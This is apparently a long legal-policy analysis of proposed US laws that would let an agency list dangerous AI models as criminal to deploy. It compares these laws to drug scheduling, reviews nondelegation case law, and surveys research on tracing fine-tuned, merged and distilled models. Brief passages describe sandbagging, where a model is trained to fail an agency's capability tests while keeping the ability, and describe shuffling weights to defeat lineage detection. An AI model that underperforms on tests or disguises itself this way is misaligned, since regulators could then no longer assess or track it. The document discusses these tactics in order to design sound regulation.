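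The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, but the programme would only report on each system, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The bill's sponsor seems to have wanted evidence first and restrictions later, because the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

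Besides banning superintelligence, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a procedure for reviewing models, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. The regulator, which *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) calls the Department of Artificial Intelligence, would then police the industry.

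The summary doesn't define "advanced" or give the department power to define it, although such a power has reportedly been part of the plan. The omission is serious because the prison terms apply to breaches of both the pause and the ban. If the department could define the term, its definition would work as a class listing and could turn ordinary research into a crime. Even without that power, the department would influence how long breaching the pause remained a crime, since the pause would end only when the department's rules were ready.

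### Changing the test

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only remove models from the Act's coverage, whereas the DEA can bring new drugs within the criminal law. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the 10^26 figure, or the revenue and spending figures that identify large developers. Any change would go through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's responses before making a final rule. The new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule, and it would apply only to duties arising later.

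This is a cautious design for a criminal statute, because no official could suddenly extend the Secretary's power to a whole new group of developers. But it fits the technology poorly. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk and no others, but raising a threshold can't bring in small, capable models such as o1-mini. If the dangerous models of 2028 need only 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary will have to ask Congress for a new law.

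Under Hawley's bill, the definition of an advanced system could change only with Congress's approval. That would avoid much of the argument over whether an agency may constitutionally widen a crime. But each change would have to wait for a vote, and a list is supposed to prevent that delay.

Anthropic's draft is even more rigid. It would permanently bar Commerce from setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model, and it would override many state laws. Hashim calls this indefensible, given that one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI may be fully able to improve itself within a year. The criticism is fair when applied to evaluators, whose methods will certainly need updating, but less convincing when applied to the test for blocking a model. A threshold of 50 casualties doesn't become obsolete when models improve, and there is a good case for letting Congress define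 a catastrophe.

At the other extreme, the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government both write the standards and apply them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. No drug regulator has comparable power over research that has not yet produced a drug.

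### Fines and prison terms

Most of the July FRONTIER text relies on civil penalties. A developer that broke the reporting or evaluation rules would face up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement would cost a large developer $10,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company that size.

The penalties for disobeying an emergency order are much heavier. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily, so a developer that kept Model A running for 30 days after a complete suspension could owe $300 million. Anyone who "willfully" violates an order, or willfully directs, induces or procures a violation, also commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both.

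For a large company, the civil penalty would be the greater threat, since its maximum is ten times the criminal fine. The prison term is aimed at the people who run the company. An executive who told engineers to ignore the order could be guilty without handling the model personally. Proving wilfulness should be fairly easy in that case, because an order takes effect only when Commerce serves it on the developer.

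Under Hawley's bill, a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no maximum. The bill doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, though one extra word would settle this. Federal criminal statutes often use the word "fined", while the FRONTIER Act uses "civil penalty" for civil fines, so a prosecutor could argue that the offence is criminal. The developer would reply that the bill provides no prison term and requires no guilty state of mind. The answer would affect the burden of proof and the right to a jury.

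Sanders and Casar compare their bill's 20-year maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means that the government could dissolve them. Both penalties would apply to attempts as well as completed violations.

In the SAFE AI Act outline, Jacobs promises civil penalties and doesn't mention criminal ones. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but that liability depends on what a model does after release. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that defied the judge's order would presumably be in contempt of court, which federal judges can already punish with fines or imprisonment.

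### The closest match to drug scheduling

The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to basing criminal liability on a regulator's list. Congress would write the offence and the penalty, an official would decide that a particular product was too dangerous, and someone could go to prison for deploying it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has longer sentences, but prosecutors would have to prove that the model fit the description in its main offence. SAFE includes a similar power to block models, but its sponsors have not mentioned a crime of deploying a blocked one.

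The emergency order most resembles temporary drug scheduling, but it is fairer in some ways. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, and a provisional order would last at most 45 days, compared with two years for a temporary drug listing. The bill would also make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not avoid the safeguards by citing that risk in another export-control letter, although it might try to justify a letter by citing foreign spies instead.

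The bill has no general prohibition like the one on drugs listed by DEA, which nobody may sell without authorisation. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal court injunctions have a similar reach. If Model A's weights were already public, a stranger who offered copies for download would not break the order unless that person was working with the developer. The hospital running Model B for its own patients would probably be safe too, and Model C's developer could continue until it received its own order.

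To turn these orders into a list, Congress would have to forbid everyone, not just the recipient, from deploying a blocked model without authorisation. It would also have to let orders become permanent. A final order must be justified by an imminent risk every 90 days, whereas the DEA doesn't have to keep showing that heroin is dangerous. The 90-day requirement suits a sudden emergency but is awkward for a model that will be just as able to help a terrorist in five years.

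A permanent listing would need both the outside scientific check that the bill leaves out and a reliable exception for research. The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but an order can also stop internal use, including the developer's own safety tests. The Secretary could write a research exception into each order, but a registration system like DEA's would be safer because researchers would know before the order arrived whether they could keep working.

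## May Congress let an agency decide what is criminal?

Congress can probably let an agency decide this, as long as Congress creates the offence, sets the penalty and gives the agency real guidance about what to list. The Supreme Court has struck down legislation for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935. But both cases concerned rules backed by criminal penalties, and the Court has never settled whether Congress must give more specific guidance than usual when an agency's decisions help define a crime.

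Article I of the Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Congress can't transfer that power, but it can let officials make rules under a statute if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. The test is lenient. Judge Miller's opinion in *United States of America v. Gregory W. Pheasant* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, cites standards that passed it, such as "just and reasonable" rates and "fair and equitable" prices.

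### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The Supreme Court approved crimes based on agency rules in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Congress had authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to regulate the use of forest reserves, and had made it an offence to break the Secretary's rules. The defendants had grazed sheep in the Sierra Forest Reserve without the permit the rules required. They argued that the Secretary had no power to make this a crime. Justice Lamar's opinion for the Court held that Congress itself had made it a crime, by declaring violations punishable and fixing the penalty.

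*United States v. Grimaud* is less helpful for an AI list than it first appears, because the defendants were grazing sheep on federal land. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, they had at most an implied licence to graze there, which Congress could restrict. A company that runs Model A on its own servers isn't using federal property.

The 1991 decision on temporary drug scheduling is much closer. The DEA had temporarily put a stimulant known as "Euphoria" in schedule I. While that order was in force, DEA agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted the couple, and Daniel was sentenced to 42 months in prison and Lyrissa to 27, according to the appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Touby*. They appealed, arguing that Congress had given the Attorney General too much power to decide what was criminal.

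In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that delegating the power to define crimes required something more. Justice O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that the scheduling law was valid even if they were right, because its restrictions on the Attorney General would satisfy a stricter test. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard, weigh the statutory factors, give 30 days' notice and consider the health department's comments. The drug also had to meet the criteria for schedule I. The Court therefore didn't decide whether a stricter test applied.

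The Toubys' lawyer also objected at oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court that the law gave the Attorney General "unchecked power" to both make and enforce the prohibition. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided among the three branches, not how Congress divides work within one of them. An AI statute would have less of this problem if the Commerce Department kept the list, because the Justice Department would bring the prosecutions. The Court also accepted the bar on suing over a temporary listing, partly because a defendant could still challenge the listing at trial.

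### The case for a stricter rule

Three justices called for a tighter limit in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and made failing to do so a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Congress left the Attorney General to specify how the law applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. Four justices upheld the law because they read it as requiring the Attorney General to register all of these people as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority of the Court wanted to.

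Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Under Gorsuch's approach, Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct, but it can let officials fill in details or find the facts that determine whether a rule applies. He objected that the 2006 law let the country's chief prosecutor write a criminal code. He viewed *Touby* more favorably, as a case in which Congress had arguably left the executive to find facts. A drafter who wants an AI list to survive under a more demanding Court should therefore ask the agency for findings of fact wherever possible.

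Some scholars would make the rule stricter only for crimes. Andrew and Carissa Hessick argued in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2021 that criminal law already receives special treatment elsewhere. For example, courts resolve some ambiguities in the defendant's favour, and the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. On this view, it would be odd not to apply a stricter rule when an agency defines the crime. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that enacting a criminal law originally meant specifying both the forbidden act and the punishment, and that the Court in *Grimaud* was wrong to accept a law that specified only the punishment.

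The most recent test of these arguments is the case of Gregory Pheasant, whom rangers accused of riding a motorcycle at night without a taillight on federal land in Nevada, in breach of an Interior Department rule. Under the statute, knowingly and wilfully breaking the department's land rules is punishable by up to a year in prison. A district judge dismissed the charge, ruling that the statute gave the department too little guidance. The appeals court reinstated the charge in February 2025 and refused to rehear the case in October.

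Patrick Bumatay was one of the judges who dissented from that refusal, according to the Daily Journal's *Trump-appointed judges urge Congress to reclaim power to define crimes* (2025). A dissent published by the Ninth Circuit (2025) argued that Congress must define at least the criminal act and the penalty. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a libertarian law firm, urged the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the land statute identifies no criminal conduct.

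A listing offence would be easier to defend than the taillight rule because Congress would have described the act itself and left only the choice of models to the agency. A judge applying the dissent's rule strictly might still object that deploying software isn't wrong in itself, so only the listing makes it criminal. But that objection is less likely to succeed because it would also threaten most of the drug schedules.

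### Why the lenient rule survives

Miller answered in Pheasant's case that a power "does not become more legislative" because criminal penalties enforce it. The doctrine exists to keep lawmaking in Congress, so the question is how much discretion the agency has, whatever the punishment. Miller also noted that the Supreme Court had applied the ordinary test to wartime price controls enforced through criminal penalties. That example is more useful for AI regulation than *Grimaud*, since price controls govern private business on private property.

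Miller's reading of the precedents is convincing, but it doesn't fully answer the Hessicks. If the separation of powers protects individual liberty, as Miller accepts, it seems reasonable to enforce it more strictly when prison is at stake. The precedents also aren't uniform, since in 1947 the Supreme Court explained its two 1935 decisions partly by noting that both concerned a power to create new federal crimes. Miller could instead have relied on other protections defendants already have, such as the requirement of fair notice, which reduce the need for a special rule about delegation.

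The Supreme Court declined to tighten the general rule in June 2025. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, for which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets compulsory contributions from telecoms companies. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC. Roberts, who had joined the *Gundy* dissent, voted with the majority. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), begins, "It's been another bad year for nondelegation."

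However, the decision doesn't prove that the Court would reject a stricter rule for crimes. The case involved no criminal penalty, and AEI, a conservative think tank, points out that the challengers argued that the fund failed the existing test rather than directly asking for a new one. A post on Notice & Comment notes that all three main opinions emphasised that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. That principle would apply to a power as large as banning the most widely used models and imprisoning anyone who deploys them.

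Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the Court declined to revisit the subject in a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on refrigerants. The docket for Pheasant's petition, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the government opposed review in May and that the Court scheduled the petition for discussion on 28 September. If the Court refuses to hear Pheasant's case, the question from *Touby* would remain open. A refusal wouldn't mean that the justices agreed with Miller, because the Court turns down most petitions without deciding whether the lower court was right.

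### Two ways to write the power

Suppose Congress makes it a crime, with a maximum of five years in prison, knowingly to deploy a listed model without authorisation. It could then give the Commerce Secretary a broad power to make the list:

> The Secretary may list any artificial intelligence model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Or it could write a more detailed clause based on temporary drug scheduling:

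> The Secretary may list a general-purpose model for up to two years after finding in writing that the listing is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Secretary must consider test results showing whether the model can materially help someone cause mass casualties, whether people can already get the same help elsewhere, and whether a lesser restriction would be enough. The Secretary must publish the proposed listing and its grounds at least 30 days in advance, and must consider a written evaluation from an independent scientific office.

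Courts would probably uphold the broad clause today. "Unreasonable risk" is no vaguer than "public interest". Congress also used the phrase in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, and makes knowing or wilful violations a crime. Courts also read a delegation together with the rest of its statute. If Congress had stated elsewhere in the law that it was meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, a judge could use that purpose to interpret "risk".

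On its own, though, the broad clause doesn't specify what kind of risk counts. The Secretary could list a model because it helps people make nerve gas, but also because it displaces office workers or gives political answers that the administration dislikes. To decide whether a risk is "unreasonable," the Secretary must also weigh any of these harms against the model's benefits. The *Gundy* dissenters wanted Congress to make these policy choices, and a court that cared about proportionality might also expect Congress to have made more of them.

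The detailed clause is much safer. The government could argue that *Touby* settles the matter, because the clause contains nearly all the restrictions that O'Connor relied on and adds some of its own. Two of the factors are questions of fact about what the model can do and what else is available. Even the question about lesser restrictions is narrower than a general weighing of costs and benefits. If the Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule for crimes, *Touby* suggests that a clause like this could meet it.

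The match isn't perfect, because an AI agency would often have no record of past abuse to consider, and predicting harm requires more judgment than counting seizures. A drafter could limit that judgment by requiring the agency to publish its testing methods in advance. The two-year limit probably helps less with this problem than the findings do, since O'Connor didn't include a time limit among the restrictions on the Attorney General's discretion. It would still prevent an emergency decision from becoming permanent by neglect.

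A statute that let private auditors put models on the list, or veto listings, would invite a separate challenge. The scheme in *Consumers' Research* relied on a private company for calculations, and the Court approved it partly because the FCC kept the final decision. Giving the veto to another government department, as drug law does, would avoid that problem.

Under the detailed clause, every required finding gives a developer or defendant something to dispute, and a careless agency could lose a listing that would have survived under the broad clause. That risk seems worth accepting, because losing one listing is much less damaging than losing the power to list anything.

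### Listing models under an older law

An agency might try to list models without waiting for Congress by relying on a statute written for another purpose. The export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such an attempt. A listing of this kind would be harder to defend than one under either clause, because a court would first ask whether Congress had granted the power at all.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it can claim a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies towards renewable energy under a general provision of the Clean Air Act. An administration that used an old statute to control who may run the leading AI models would face the same objection.

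The reach of the major questions doctrine became less certain in February 2026, when the Court ruled on President Trump's tariffs. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President "regulate" importation during an emergency. The Court held that this phrase doesn't authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Six justices agreed on the result but, according to the law firm Venable (2026), only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett supported the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine.

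The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split three ways. Three justices relied on the doctrine, Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The doctrine survives, since majorities had already applied it to domestic regulation, but the Court hasn't settled whether it covers emergencies and foreign affairs. Reason (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that there is "no exception" for emergency statutes, but a majority didn't join that passage. Kavanaugh had observed in *Consumers' Research* that the Court hadn't used the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases.

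This matters for AI because the government would probably describe a listing as a national security measure. It could also argue that restricting two models from one company is too small a step to count as a major question. A challenger would reply that the question is major because the government could use the same power to restrict any model. A challenger would be wise to argue first that the words of the statute don't cover the case, rather than depend on the major questions doctrine. In a dispute like Anthropic's, that would mean arguing that answering a foreign customer's question isn't an export. The tariff case shows that such an argument can win votes from both camps in the majority.

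The Court's 2024 decision in *Garland v. Cargill* shows more directly that courts may reject an agency's attempt to widen a crime. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to help it fire rapidly. The federal firearms bureau had long told owners that many of these devices were legal, but in 2018 it decided that they counted as machine guns, which most people may not possess. The Court rejected the new interpretation six to three. Congress had defined a machine gun by how many shots it fires with a single function of the trigger, and the majority found that a rifle with a bump stock fires only one.

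If an old criminal statute remained ambiguous, a defendant could also invoke lenity, the rule that courts should resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour. The justices disagree about how much ambiguity the rule requires. Gorsuch would apply it fairly readily, while Kavanaugh thinks ordinary interpretation will nearly always produce an answer first. Lenity is therefore more useful to a defendant as a supporting argument than as the main one.

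In 1892 the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors punish a margarine dealer for not keeping the books a Treasury regulation required, because Congress hadn't clearly made that failure a crime. Judges in two bump-stock cases in 2021 drew on the same line of precedent. Go Syfert's *United States v. Grimaud*, an index of later citations, quotes them as writing that Congress must speak "distinctly" if it wants the executive to define crimes. Neither passage is binding, but an AI statute can easily meet the requirement with one sentence making it an offence to deploy a model on the Secretary's list.

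An express grant of that kind would leave little room for the major questions doctrine and remove most of the ambiguity on which lenity depends. Congress would still have to give the Secretary guidance. The broad clause clearly authorises the Secretary to list models, but its weakness is that it gives so little guidance on which ones to choose.

### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

The executive branch has its own policy against creating crimes carelessly. On 9 May 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. The order states that the Code of Federal Regulations runs to more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knows how many crimes it contains. It directs agencies to publish lists of the regulatory offences that they or the Justice Department can enforce, with the penalties and required state of mind for each.

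The order describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement for them instead. It tells prosecutors to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. An agency proposing a rule that could lead to prosecution should identify the conduct that would be criminal, the statute that makes it criminal and the required state of mind. The White House also gives new strict liability rules extra review.

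Under this policy, an agency listing Model A should announce that deploying A will become a crime and state what a defendant must know to be guilty. It should also hesitate before recommending prosecution of a hospital that honestly didn't realise Model B came from A. These practices are sensible for any listing law and would take the agency almost no effort.

But the order offers only limited protection. It gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and a later President could revoke it. It also exempts the enforcement of laws and regulations related to national security or defence, an exemption that might cover most reasons for listing an AI model. And because the order concerns regulations, the government could argue that it doesn't apply to a direct command to one company. Congress would do better to put the required state of mind in the statute.

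### Ireland's drug list

An Irish case shows what can happen when a court finds that a listing power is too vague. Ireland's constitution gives its parliament the sole power to make laws. Ministers can add detail only if the legislation contains enough "principles and policies" to guide them, a test similar to the American one. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1977 let the government declare a substance a controlled drug, but the clause set no criteria for choosing one. Stanislav Bederev, charged with possessing the stimulant methylethcathinone with intent to supply it, argued that the power was unconstitutional.

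The High Court ruled against Bederev, but in March 2015 the Court of Appeal struck down the power. This voided every listing made under it, so people could lawfully possess about a hundred substances, including ecstasy. Parliament passed an emergency law within hours to restore the bans. It took effect about two days after the judgment and couldn't retroactively criminalize possession during the gap.

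In June 2016, Ireland's Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Bederev v Ireland*. It found the missing guidance in the rest of the 1977 Act, including the substances parliament had already listed in the schedule and the Act's stated aim of preventing the misuse of dangerous or otherwise harmful drugs. The government could add only drugs that fitted this scheme. The same reasoning might save the broad AI clause if the rest of the statute stated a clear purpose and Congress had listed some models itself, but it couldn't save the clause if the statute contained little else.

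The two Irish courts read the same Act and reached opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to rely on a judge to find the guidance later. The two-day gap did limited damage in Ireland because the police could resume seizing ecstasy once the new law was in force. If an American court struck down an AI list, the developer of a listed model could lawfully publish its weights the same day. Congress might restore the list within days, but it couldn't punish the publication or recall the copies.

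## Would a listing reach modified copies and similar models?

A listing that named only Model A would cover neither the hospital's fine-tuned Model B nor the rival's independently trained Model C. Congress could cover B by extending the listing to models made from A's weights, which current tests can often detect. C is harder to cover because it shares only A's capabilities. Drug law has an analogue clause, which treats an unlisted substance as listed if it is substantially similar to a listed one. Appeals courts have upheld that clause, but some judges doubt that anyone knows what "substantially similar" means for a molecule, and the term is even harder to define for a model.

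### From salts to compressed copies

A listing in a drug schedule usually covers more than one molecule. When Congress put opiates in schedule I, it included their salts, isomers, esters and ethers. A salt is the drug combined with an acid, often to make it dissolve better. An isomer has the same atoms in a different arrangement. An ester or ether carries an extra group of atoms, which the body can sometimes strip off again. If the schedule left these forms out, a dealer could make a listed drug legal with one routine laboratory step.

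AI models change form even more easily. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, which shrinks the model so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The result behaves almost like the original, much as a salt does. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average, and needs no training. Fine-tuning can leave a model's abilities almost untouched or change them a great deal, so B is more like an isomer. A distilled model may have learned only from another model's answers and have none of its weights, which has no good parallel in chemistry.

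Isomers also show why a rule about derivatives should allow exemptions. Levomethorphan is a schedule II opioid, while its mirror image, dextromethorphan, is an ordinary cough suppressant that Congress exempted by name. If the hospital's training happened to remove A's ability to help with weapons, a statute covering every derivative would still make B illegal unless the hospital could get an exemption.

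### Name, hash, lineage or capability

An agency could identify a listed model by its name, by a hash, by its lineage or by its capabilities. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file, however small, produces a different code. Lineage here means descent from A's weights. If the agency listed A, each method would cover different models:

| | Name | Hash of the weights | Lineage | Capability |
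| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy under a new name | Only if the law covers other names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantised copy | Only if the law covers altered copies | No | Yes | Usually |
| Model B, fine-tuned from A | No | No | Yes | If it keeps the ability |
| Merge of A with another model | No | No | Yes, unless the law sets a minimum share | If it keeps the ability |
| Model trained on A's answers | No | No | Only if the law counts outputs | If it gains the ability |
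| Model C | No | No | No | If it has the ability |

A list that identifies models by name would be easy to publish and understand. But even if the law covered a listed model under its other names, as the drug schedules do for drugs, a developer could keep the name and replace the model. The listing would then apply to a newer model that might be safer and that the agency had never tested.

Hashes almost never match the wrong file. A website that hosts models could easily find exact copies by automatically comparing every upload with a list of hashes. But a hash would be nearly useless for defining a crime, because changing one weight out of billions would make A lawful again.

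A listing based on lineage would still cover a model after renaming and most modifications, but it can also cover many harmless models. The listed model, A, may itself come from an older, harmless model, and a small poetry-writing program made from A may have lost everything that worried the agency. The law should therefore cover A's descendants but not its ancestors, and should let people show that a descendant is harmless.

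Only a capability test would cover C. Developers could evade it by training a model to do badly on the agency's tests while keeping the underlying ability. A capability test could also apply to companies that had nothing to do with A.

### Is the model listed, or the product?

The Commerce Department's first letter in June 2026 named both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it had named only Fable 5, Anthropic could have kept supplying the same underlying model to foreigners under the name Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

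Listing the underlying weights would close that gap, but it would also restrict a version whose safeguards worked. The department's second letter suggests a solution. Mythos, the less protected product, became available again first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it. A statute could handle this more neatly by listing the weights and then authorising particular products, each with its own safeguards and permitted users.

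The EU also starts from the model, and would presumably count Fable and Mythos as one model, since both seem to come from the same large training run. The European Commission (2025) takes this broad view because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission uses a different rule when somebody else modifies the model. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

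If A took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold for modifying it would be about 6.7 × 10^24. Suppose A has 100 billion weights and the hospital fine-tunes it on a billion word fragments of medical text. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each fragment, which gives a total of 6 × 10^20, or about 1/11,000 of the threshold. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rule. When a modification exceeds the threshold, the Commission limits the new provider's documentation duties to that modification.

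The one-third figure is a sensible way to keep small businesses out of the paperwork, but a poor way to decide whether B is still dangerous. Merging two models takes almost no computing, and a short fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards, while a long one might make a model excellent at translating Finnish and no more dangerous than before. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the figure as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. A criminal statute would work better if liability depended directly on the dangerous capability.

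### How well can tests show that B came from A?

The best evidence of B's origin will often be ordinary records, such as a download log, a training script or an email. Tests matter more when a developer has hidden the origin or nobody wrote it down. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosts nearly three million model repositories, and cites research showing that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

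Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights so little that comparing them with the original's reveals the connection. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, instead of the full file of about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with known models. The weights of a heavily quantised copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.998 for similarity to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. In their main benchmark, the tool found the correct parent for all 13 models tested and made no false matches in 107 comparisons.

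These results are good, but the sample is small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, a method with a true false-match rate of nearly 3% could plausibly have made no errors in them, and a method that misses one parent in five could plausibly have succeeded 13 times out of 13.

One way to disguise a model is to shuffle its internal units and rearrange their connections to match, which moves most of its weights to different places in the file without changing its answers. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that this defeats three of the four kinds of evidence their tool uses. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Deliberate disguise would at least help the prosecution prove mens rea, since people have little reason to scramble a model they believe is legal.

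Tests can also show that two models are related without showing that one came from the other. Suppose a developer built A from an older public model, and a university fine-tuned the same older model. A simple comparison would show that the university's model is related to A, even though the university didn't build it from A.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) determine which of two models was derived from the other by comparing them with a third model from the same family. The changes that turn a parent into each of two children usually point in almost unrelated directions. But the changes that would turn one child into its parent or its sibling overlap, because both include undoing that child's own training. The method identified the correct parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs drawn from 176 models.

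It was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, the distinction a court would need to make in the university's case. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%. That is an average error rate of more than one in six, which is far too high for a conviction without other evidence.

All these comparisons require the weights. Investigators who don't have them can only send the suspect model questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer. A model that makes the same mistakes probably has the same ancestry. The test identified 87.8% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. Four older methods identified 7%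 to 19% under the same conditions.

One of those older methods had done much better in tests by Li and colleagues, where it found 91.25% of 160 related pairs and made about one false match in 2,400. Zhang and colleagues' comparison was harder for the older methods because it often put the questions to the original and the suspect in different formats. When everything used the same plain format, the older methods did far better. A court would therefore need to know how a test performs under the conditions in which investigators used it, which a single published error rate wouldn't show.

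Even a 1% false-match rate would be a problem for mass screening, because an agency that tested 2.9 million unrelated models would wrongly flag about 29,000. The rate matters less when investigators already have reason to suspect one company. Zhang and colleagues did not test models whose owners were trying to evade detection, and they warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

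Merged models have several parents, which many tests don't account for. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for naming a single ancestor without a proven limit on false matches, and proposes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors. In one trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. For one merge of three models, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated each parent's share to within about one percentage point. Congress could use such estimates to exclude merges in which A has a very small share, but the filter would be rough because a parent that supplies 20% of the weights doesn't necessarily supply 20% of the ability to design a weapon.

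### Models trained on A's answers

If a model was distilled only from A's answers, investigators cannot detect this by comparing its weights with A's. They have to look for A's influence in the distilled model's behaviour instead.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version is much better at predicting one outside model's answers, that model was probably its teacher. When the researchers knew that the true teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it almost perfectly.

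Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught the model was harder. In controlled tests with a teacher that the researchers hadn't used to calibrate the method, accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method wrongly identified a substitute in 5 of 19 cases. With only a teacher's final answers, and not the written reasoning that preceded them, the method failed to identify the teacher of any real-world model tested. Companies that hide their models' reasoning from customers would also hide much of this evidence, although they could give it to investigators.

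*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) reports better results. The test detected every distilled model with the false-positive rate set at 2%, but Chen and Du tried it with only one teacher model and relied on that model's reasoning.

A watermark would give stronger evidence. A developer can make a model produce text with a slightly unusual statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a computer can detect. *TextSeal* (2026) found that the pattern carried over into models trained on the watermarked text. But later training can weaken or remove it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also points out that a watermark doesn't help with answers that people collected before the developer added it. A government that wanted this evidence would have to require watermarks when a model is first released, long before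 it knew whether it would list the model.

The larger problem with covering distillation is overreach. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on 32 of its answers, but training on 32 solved maths problems wouldn't teach a student to build a weapon. They also found it difficult to assemble clean test cases because modern models' lineages were already heavily entangled. If any training on A's answers brought a model under A's listing, listing A could make a large part of the industry's output illegal. The law should cover a distilled model only if it has gained the capability that led to A's listing.

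### The Analogue Act

Congress faced the drug version of this problem in the 1980s, when underground chemists were altering listed drugs faster than DEA could schedule the results. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 was its answer. The definition is in section 802(32) of title 21, and section 813 sets out the consequence. Courts generally read the two sections together as requiring that:

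- the substance's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in schedule I or II
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than such a drug's, or the defendant represents or intends that it is
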